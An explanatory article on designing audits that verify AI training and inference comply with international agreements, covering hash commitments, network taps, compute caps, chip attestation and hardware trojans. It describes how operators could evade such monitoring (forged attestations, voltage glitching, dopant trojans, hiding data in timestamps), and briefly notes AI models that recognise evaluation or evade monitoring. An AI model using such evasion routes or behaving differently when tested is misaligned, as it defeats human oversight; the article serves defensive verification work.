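# Verifying that AI training and deployment comply with international agreements: design requirements for an audit system

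## What is an AI compute audit, and why would states want one?

An AI compute audit is an inspection of the AI work that a data centre's computers have done. ("Compute" means computing power and the machines that supply it.) The operator declares which AI models it trained or ran, and an outside party checks samples of the work against those declarations and against rules that both sides have accepted. A regulator could audit domestic companies this way, but most of the research addresses a harder case, an agreement between rival states. Each state wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will hand over its models, data or users' conversations to provide it.

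### What the machines do

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets these numbers. The developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, repeatedly comparing its predictions with what came next and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests. The model produces each reply one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one.

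Training and deploying a model both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Data centres do this on AI accelerators, chips designed for that arithmetic, of which Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. The same accelerator can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, which is a major reason an audit would be needed.

Frontier AI requires so much hardware that outside observers can find physical evidence of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described training runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and the biggest clusters have grown considerably since. Such facilities need buildings, power and cooling. The chips come through a narrow supply chain, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors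 could visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none of them leaves. Software and data are much harder to track, since anyone who has a program or a dataset can copy it in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the 2025 Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, build their proposals around chips because states can place verifiable controls on a physical object more easily than on data or algorithms.

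However, counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Monitoring power use probably won't distinguish them either, since Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-resourced state could make it hard to classify workloads from power consumption alone. An audit therefore needs some form of access to the data, which is what operators most want to keep from outsiders.

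### Why a state would want proof

Two governments may both prefer that neither rush to build a dangerous kind of AI, but each may fear being the only one to hold back. If neither can check what the other is doing, each has reason to press on whatever it has promised. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who end up worse off because neither can rely on the other. Verification can make an agreement possible in such a situation. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible in part because new ways of verifying missiles had widened the range of agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union could realistically sign.

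Shavit draws on another nuclear precedent. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how they are configured and how long they run. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states with civilian programmes are not making bomb material. AI chips can also serve both permitted and prohibited uses, and verifying that they serve only permitted ones might even let governments relax export controls on them. The parallel is imperfect because inspectors can weigh uranium and swab surfaces for traces of it, whereas a computation that finished last month may leave nothing behind unless somebody recorded it at the time.

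The other difficulty is secrecy, because the openness that would reassure a rival may also expose trade secrets, military uses or security holes, and a human inspector cannot be made to forget confidential material. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that a computer program has an advantage over a human inspector because both sides can examine its code line by line beforehand to check that it will retain and transmit only what the job needs. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have demonstrated this approach by running mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations. But the demonstration relied on security features built into commercial chips, which Harack doubts would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

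Scher and Thiergart, who work on verification, allow that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if export controls preserved its lead and very strong security prevented the theft of model weights. It could then govern frontier AI through domestic law. The case for a compute audit between rivals therefore depends on judging that no single country will keep such a lead, or that it would be unwise to rely on one doing so.

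### Prover, verifier and a committed record

Researchers call the audited party the prover. It runs the computers and claims to comply with the agreement. The verifier checks those claims. In the hardest case, the verifier is a rival state whose intelligence services would want the prover's data. Under a treaty between two powers, each would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

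The verifier needs assurance that the prover will not rewrite its records after learning which ones will be inspected, and a hash commitment provides it. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any data into a short, fixed-length string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find two different pieces of data that give the same string.

Suppose a record is a single word, a model's reply "hello". The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns it into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. On Monday the prover sends the verifier those 64 characters and keeps the reply to itself. Six weeks later the verifier challenges the prover to produce the record. If the prover produces "hello", anyone can run the function again and get the same 64 characters. If it changes even one letter and produces "Hello", the result begins 185f8db3, and the verifier can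 see that the record was altered. If the prover says it has lost the record, it also fails the challenge.

In practice, one word is too short, because a verifier could hash every common greeting and look for a match. Real schemes therefore commit to longer stretches of data or add random characters before hashing. A more basic limit is that a hash can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that it is true. If a prover commits to a false account on Monday, it can produce the same account six weeks later and the hashes will match. The audit therefore needs evidence that was not written by the prover, and a way to test whether the recorded work could have produced the recorded result.

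The traffic on the data centre's cables is the obvious place to collect such evidence. Engineers distinguish north-south traffic, which enters or leaves the data centre, from east-west traffic, which runs between machines inside it. A user's question and the model's answer travel north-south. East-west traffic includes the intermediate numbers that accelerators exchange when a model is split across them. These numbers are far greater in volume than the questions and answers, and they mean little on their own. An auditor can draw the boundary around the whole building or a smaller group of machines, and monitor the traffic that crosses it.

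### Where politics stands in December 2026

No agreement yet requires this kind of audit. Governments have discussed AI risk more in the autumn of 2026 than ever before, but they have agreed only on channels, principles and declarations.

The United States and China come closest to the situation the research addresses. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials planned to use the next meeting to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems (VOA, 2026).

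After that meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. A compute audit would not help much with this, because whether an officer approved a strike is a question about military procedure. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious effort would make rules on AI-enabled weapons only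 partly verifiable.

The Paris Call, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November, comes closer in its wording, because Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where participants want immediate results. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the commitments, which cover a common framework for evaluating models, early warning of serious incidents, and developers' duties to admit independent evaluators and build in ways to shut systems down. None of these commitments lets one state check another's data centres. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the first governments to sign as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The two leading AI powers were not among them, although Bessent attended the talks. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's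 Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

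Under an accord with the Trump administration, leading US companies are to hire external auditors of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is domestic, each company picks its own auditor, and foreign governments get no evidence from it.

### How the idea developed

Technical research began before there was any such diplomacy. Shavit proposed in 2023 that firmware on each AI chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the transcripts account for the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could hide a stockpile. The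 scheme covered only large training runs. Shavit acknowledged that a model trained in breach of the rules could later run undetected on consumer hardware, and that many chips already sold lacked the security features the scheme needed.

The following year Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification methods for a US-Chinese agreement. They describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets the verifier confirm the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips, for example, supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm how 7 million of those were used, a run that needs a million did not take place there that month, though it could have been spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart credit forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues with progress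 on the last step of compute accounting. They also think re-running part of the declared work would require computers that both governments trust, which they call a tall order.

Harack and colleagues studied that problem in 2025 under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that treaties may have to cover very sensitive uses. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so within a few years of serious work. One of their schemes combines special-purpose recording hardware in each data centre with a separate facility, monitored by both sides, where programs would check the prover's data without revealing it.

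Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, revised the plan in a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The new design moves the checking into the prover's own facility, so confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. It needs no digital chip that both sides must trust. It works with accelerators already in use, because new ones take years to arrive and a treaty might need verification within months. It covers inference as well as training, down to individual computations, because Cankaya argues that totals alone would reveal little about whether a state had followed detailed rules. The design is still only a proposal, and Cankaya published it with a list of open questions and an invitation to experts to find mistakes.

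### The system in outline

To record the evidence, Cankaya would place network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, where data enter and leave a group of AI servers. The taps send hashes of the traffic to both sides, which commits the prover to it, while the prover keeps the original records. Days or months later, the verifier can challenge a random selection of the hashes, and the prover must load the matching records into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers on the prover's site. There, separate computers controlled by different parties check that the records match the hashes, repeat the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and check that the work follows the agreed rules. If these computers reach the same verdict, they send it to both sides in a format agreed beforehand, and no other information leaves the environment.

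## What would the system have to check, and against whom?

An auditor cannot test a promise to develop AI responsibly. The two states have to turn each rule into a claim about data that a computer can examine before engineers can decide what the network taps should record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a wide range of rules can be written as claims about models, data and code. "Data" here includes users' prompts and the model's replies as well as training text, and "code" mostly means the training algorithm and its settings. Once an auditor knows which models, data and code an operator used, the remaining work is to test them, and the same equipment can be used for very different rules.

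### From four rules to four kinds of record

| Rule | Record the auditor needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of operations | Model design, training data, settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way | Calculate the operations and repeat parts of the run |
| Inference only at this site | Inputs and outputs of each job, with hashes of the weights | Run the declared model on the same input and compare outputs |
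| Approved models only | The same, plus a list of approved hashes | Check that the hash is on the list and that this model produced the output |
| No forbidden uses | Full text of prompts and replies, and the actions the model took | Screen the content |

The arithmetic for a compute cap is simple. Training takes roughly six operations (single additions or multiplications) per weight for each token of training text, so training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a cap of 10^26. It is harder to know whether the declared numbers are true, and existing laws don't solve this. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures that developers report themselves.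 None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect a developer splitting a run so that each part fell below the threshold.

An "inference only" claim looks easier to check, because the weights should never change, but a site that never changes them can still contribute to training. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that some verification schemes suit only one narrow claim of this kind, while others can handle several rules. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, and software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The attempts are inference, so an operator could generate them at an inference-only site, then send them to another site and adjust the weights there. Every job at the first site would pass the test. A treaty would have to restrict where the outputs go,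 or accept the gap.

An auditor can detect a secretly retrained model because its hash can't match any on the list of approved models. The test also needs the replay, because an operator could otherwise show the auditor an approved model and run a different one. Cankaya proposes that the list also cover scaffolding, the software that gives a model instructions and tools, and that it apply to models a developer uses only internally.

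Forbidden uses are the hardest of the four to check. Cankaya's examples include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and help with weapons of mass destruction for unapproved users. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* also calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Keeping such records is straightforward, but judging them is harder because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus. Any one screening program will also have blind spots that a cheat can learn to exploit. Cankaya's partial answer is to keep the records, so that a cheat has to evade future screening software as well as today's.

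Cankaya deliberately designs for the case in which a state uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The chip count and the model's hash would both still be correct. He reasons that an audit that can catch this can also catch an unapproved model or a secret training run, provided the audit replays jobs to account for the traffic.

### Four ways to cheat

An operator can hand over perfect records of everything it declares and still cheat by leaving something out. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that:

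1. the operator's declarations are accurate, so the training or inference really happened as described;
2. the declared work complies with the rules;
3. the declared machines did no undeclared work;
4. there are no undeclared machines on a scale that matters.

Accuracy and compliance are separate because an operator might report honestly and still be in breach. It might declare a model that never received approval, hoping that nobody checks, or list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences.

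A cheat will choose whichever of the four routes is least likely to be detected. Suppose a verifier would detect a false declaration 90% of the time, a non-compliant model 90% of the time, undeclared work on a known machine 80% of the time, and a hidden data centre 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues would rate the whole regime at about 20%, and raising either 90% figure to 99% would add almost nothing. They allow that a cheat might instead combine small violations across several routes. Cankaya's taps and auditing environment address the first three routes. Finding hidden data centres takes other methods, such as intelligence work and tracking chips.

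Baker and colleagues also limit their claims to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They chose that scale partly to leave consumer hardware and small clusters alone, and they concede that an advanced model might do harm even when run at a smaller scale.

### Totals or individual computations?

Cankaya wants the evidence to divide a data centre's work into individual forward passes. A forward pass is one trip of data through the model and, in ordinary text generation, produces one token. Totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of computing used for inference, are too coarse for his purposes.

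Suppose a site spends 80% of its capacity on inference in March, all of it to answer customers' questions. In April it again spends 80% on inference, but uses a tenth of that to write propaganda under false names. An auditor who saw only the totals could not detect the change. The auditor also could not use them to check another of Cankaya's sample rules, that advanced models must reason in written steps that human supervisors can follow.

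He would use each job's input and output tokens as the main evidence, because they carry the most meaning. Two slightly different computations can produce the same tokens, so he suggests adding hashes of the numbers inside the model where the verifier needs to tell the computations apart.

This is a lot to record, and Cankaya asks his readers whether it is too ambitious. A plan from his own institute, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), has a simpler goal. It would have the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe applications. To verify the training limit, inspectors would mostly need to know where the chips are and roughly how much computing each run used, and they wouldn't need to read anybody's prompts. If two governments want only to stop large training runs, a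 system that can identify every forward pass is probably more than they need, and it handles a great deal of confidential data for no benefit.

The case for more detailed evidence is stronger if advanced AI remains in use but is allowed only under certain conditions, or if the rules are likely to change. If a system records only totals, auditors can't use its records to answer new questions about earlier work.

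In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also begin by asking how policy goals can become checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight covers auditors and inspectors, proof covers cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure covers monitoring equipment in the data centre. Cankaya's design relies heavily on infrastructure. It keeps cryptographic proofs in reserve until they are practical, and uses people mainly to guard and inspect the equipment. Many commitments need less than this. For example, Cankaya's sample rules include a regular safety summit, and attendance can be checked without a network tap.

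### What would a compute cap limit?

A cap on training operations limits the computation used to train a model, but governments care about what the model can do, and better algorithms keep changing the relation between the two. Harack and colleagues (2025) assumed that algorithms might improve quickly enough to drastically increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support this. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. Ansari cites earlier advice to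 raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods had since made training about three times as efficient. On those numbers, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, but a cap at that level, which would have prevented the original model, would now permit its equal.

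States could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction brings smaller sites into the audit. An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations and 29 days to perform 10^25. A cluster of only 1,000 chips could break a 10^25 cap within ten months. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap.

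OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity (the loss) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models' typical probability for the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

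A limit on loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, would catch some of what a compute cap misses, because a more efficient pretraining algorithm lowers the loss. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later and, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doesn't affect pretraining loss. According to his figures, which IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit barring losses below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

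Rival states would also struggle to agree on a measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that models divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13. Measuring loss per character would fix that, but the two states would still need a test text that neither had trained on. OpenAI's published scores, by contrast, come from its own internal code. Pachocki acknowledged that comparing laboratories is difficult, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

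Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed at the developer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that the share of AI development done by AI deserves as much attention as model performance. An audit system could support some of these measures by confirming that the model in use is the one evaluators tested. It would still need a full account of the machines' work, because a perplexity limit or a capability test does not cover a model that the developer never declared.

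None of this establishes that an approved model is safe. An audit can show that the model with a certain hash produced a certain reply, but whether that model should have been approved depends on earlier tests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research says that evaluating the most advanced models remains difficult. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Two states could comply fully with a badly chosen limit and still end up with the dangerous system they meant to avoid.

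### Opponents who need to stay hidden

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all of its country's companies and wants to break the rules in secret. The verifier is another such alliance, and may use the audit as cover for stealing model weights, code and training data. Both have the most advanced cyberattack capabilities in the world.

It would be hopeless to make every violation by such an opponent physically impossible. Cankaya instead relies on an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, the covert adversary, a party that is willing to cheat but not to get caught. In Cankaya's version, the system deters cheating when

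probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

Suppose a state values a secret training run at $20 billion and expects exposure to cost it $200 billion, through sanctions and a rival that no longer feels bound by the agreement. If the chance of detection is above 10%, the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain. A verifier can reach 10% without perfect defences, and a violation that takes many separate jobs gives it many chances to catch one. Ansari similarly argues that hardware should reliably show signs of tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, but need not make tampering impossible.

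Deterrence can fail if the secret run is valuable enough. If the run is worth $150 billion to the state, the verifier needs better than a 75% chance of catching it. At $250 billion, no detection rate is high enough, since even certain exposure costs the state only $200 billion. A government that expected advanced AI to give it a lasting military lead might well value the run that highly. An audit that discovers the run six months later also deters little if the state already has its advantage by then. Cankaya leaves open how large a secret project would have to be to defeat the purpose of a treaty.

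Deterrence also weakens if the prover can blame violations on malfunctions. A record that fails to match its hash could be the result of fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Suppose the verifier has a 16% chance of detecting the $20 billion run, which is well above the threshold. If the prover can pass off half of all detections as malfunctions, the effective chance falls to 8%, which is below the threshold and makes cheating worthwhile again.

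An attacker can also build a copy of the audit equipment and practise on it in private. Cankaya accepts this but argues that an attack would still have to get through every layer of the real system every time.

### What would make the system usable?

A design could satisfy all of this on paper and still arrive too late or cost too much. Cankaya sets these practical requirements:

- Engineers can add the system to AI hardware that is already in use.
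- It costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.
- Installation takes weeks or months, with parts from existing supply chains.
- Checking is automatic wherever possible, because even sparse sampling would mean screening millions of jobs a day.
- When the rules change, the two sides can update the screening software without replacing equipment.
- Security doesn't rest on a single chain of trust, such as one manufacturer and its suppliers.

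He adds that cameras, sensors or guards must watch the equipment, because he doubts that seals and tamper-resistant parts alone will stop a capable state any time soon.

The cost figures are Cankaya's guess at what governments and companies would tolerate. For a data centre with $10 billion of AI hardware, they come to $1 billion and $100 million. He says paying far more would make sense if the alternative were a catastrophe, so a more expensive system might still be worth building.

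Cankaya's timetable of weeks or months also rules out proposals for chips that count their own operations. Ansari examines these proposals and cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

Equipment that can run new screening programs is more adaptable but less secure, because it gives attackers more to exploit than a device that does one fixed job. Cankaya would keep the taps simple and unchangeable, and confine the programmable computers to the auditing environment. To avoid relying on a single chain of trust, he would have devices from different supply chains do the same work and compare the results. He doubts that either state would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign intelligence services or the supplier's own government.

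## Can two rivals rely on the same equipment?

The most convenient audit equipment would be the AI chips themselves. They are already installed, every number in the computation passes through them, and some can already produce signed statements about the software they run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what built-in features could report, including how much computing a training run used, how the chips were connected, and where they were. If two rival governments could trust these reports, they would need much less additional equipment.

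### Chips that report on themselves

The reports come from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the owner's own operating system. Engineers call the signed statement an attestation. On a chip such as Nvidia's H100, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. Anyone can check the chip's signatures using a matching public key.
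2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It won't run any other firmware. This step is called secure boot.
3. The operator loads the AI software, and the chip computes a hash of it.
4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. An operator therefore can't reuse last month's report.
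5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the declared software.

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are extending this to whole training runs. As Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the hardware keys sign a record of the initial software and also a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any data or code the operator loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

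If all the parts work, the attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a certain program and certain data. It doesn't prove that the chip did nothing else, because the operator can also run software that produces no attestations. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. Scale is another difficulty, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips and Ansari, relying on a 2024 report, notes that the protected mode on AI accelerators did not yet work across several chips at once.

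Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the checking to a dedicated component. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed attaching an open-source mechanism to AI accelerators that could withstand tampering even by states. In Petrie and Aarne's version, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and signs a certificate if the work followed the agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the strongest design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, so it doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's own reports. It could also check a small part of the arithmetic by repeating it. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so rechecking the work of one of them would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

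FlexHEG could also restrict how a chip is used in the future. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see its most distinctive advantages in international governance, where an operator could make checkable claims about both the past and future use of its chips. For claims about future use to be credible, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator if someone tried to break in.

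In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting a small open-source monitoring chip underneath each stack of high-bandwidth memory, where AI accelerators keep their weights and working data. The chip could take snapshots of the memory, record the accelerator's instructions, and recompute random samples of the work, even if the main processor were untrustworthy. Several leading accelerators use the same memory standard, so one design could serve them all, and the chip's position under the stack would make it hard to tamper with.

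### Why a rival might refuse

All of these designs produce a signature, so they depend on whoever manufactures the chip that signs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators now in use. Chinese inspectors who relied on attestations from an American data centre would be relying on keys that an American company had installed. Anyone with a copy of those keys could use an ordinary laptop to sign reports of computations that never happened. American inspectors would have the same problem with accelerators from Huawei in a Chinese data centre.

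Petrie and Aarne warn that even if rival states design the audit hardware together, one of them could leave a subtle weakness in it, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. They concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against. A device that can disable accelerators would also be a target for sabotage, and few governments would want a rival's engineers to have worked on it.

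The security features in today's chips have a poor record even against attackers much weaker than a state. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high security certification, and 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. In one common attack, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so the check wrongly passes. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that its protected mode could resist sophisticated physical tampering. In a treaty audit, the potential attacker owns the building and has months to work in it. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost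 $120 billion.

Hidden sabotage during manufacture, known as a hardware trojan, is harder still to rule out. Transistors depend on dopants, tiny amounts of other elements that the factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes research in which altering the dopants alone was enough to create a trojan. The altered chip has the same components and wiring as an unaltered one, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to show the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and compare them with the published design. That would catch added circuits but might miss a dopant trojan, which leaves the layout unchanged.

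*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures from design to fabrication and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do most damage. Neutral authorities could carry out the checks, which would help with manufacturers' reluctance to open their processes to outsiders. This advice favours an audit that relies on only a few critical chips, whereas on-chip attestation requires the verifier to trust the manufacture of every accelerator in the data centre.

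Nuclear arms control offers a discouraging precedent, as researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to examine a warhead. According to Cankaya, they have not succeeded with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." AI accelerators are far more complex than those chips, with tens of billions of transistors each.

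Even if both states were satisfied, they would face about the same delay as with chips that count their own operations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years before accelerators with FlexHEG built in could replace those without it in frontier work. Attaching the parts to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

### Using them anyway

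On-chip reports are still useful. Baker and colleagues treat them as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. On-chip features show directly what code and data a chip used, whereas inspectors using the other layers have to infer this from outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne see trusted execution environments as a stopgap that is perhaps adequate for domestic regulation, and usable between states while engineers develop something stronger.

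The extra layer helps because a cheating operator has to forge two records that agree. Suppose a false attestation would pass 50% of the time and a false traffic record 40% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both pass 20% of the time. If one company made both devices, the failures may well be related, and both could pass as often as 40% of the time. So it seems sensible to collect attestations wherever the chips already produce them, treat a bad one as a reason to investigate, and never skip another check because of a good one.

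Baker and colleagues would have the audit depend mainly on equipment that is separate from the accelerators and uses simple, open designs. Both states would vet this equipment and take random samples apart. This is much more manageable than vetting accelerators, but each state would still have to accept a digital device that the other could have sabotaged. Cankaya advises researchers to give up on getting rivals to accept anything as complex as a general-purpose processor in this way.

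### Each side trusts only its own chips

He proposes instead that each state install its own processors and have them check one another. Both states would then need to agree only on the parts that carry signals between the processors, and those parts can be simple enough to inspect.

In the network taps, for example, a processor that the verifier trusts sits inside the prover's data centre, where it reads confidential traffic and sends out hashes. The prover fears that the processor will also send out other data, and the verifier fears that the prover will alter the hashes on the way.

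The first part is a passive splitter on the optical fibre that carries the hashes out. In its simplest form, this is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Two fibres come out carrying the same signal, each dimmer than the original. One leads towards the verifier and the other to a processor the prover owns. The splitter contains no transistors or firmware, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at a moment's notice and take it to a laboratory.

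In an output cross-check, the prover computes the hashes from its own copy of the original traffic and compares them with an exact copy of what the verifier's device sends. Suppose the verifier had built the device to steal model weights, and it sent 32 bytes of weights in place of a SHA-256 hash, which is also 32 bytes long. The two might look equally random to an outsider, but the prover would find that the weights didn't match the hash it had computed. The verifier can rely on the genuine hashes because its own processor computed them. The same kind of comparison would check the verdicts that leave the auditing environment.

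The comparison works only if there is a single correct output. Cankaya therefore leaves out precise timestamps, because nobody can verify their last few digits, which could encode a message. Each side instead notes when the hashes arrive. Some devices in the system need unpredictable numbers, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, generate them with a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and commits to it with a hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them by a fixed rule. For example, if the prover picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match gives 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to choose before seeing the other's number.

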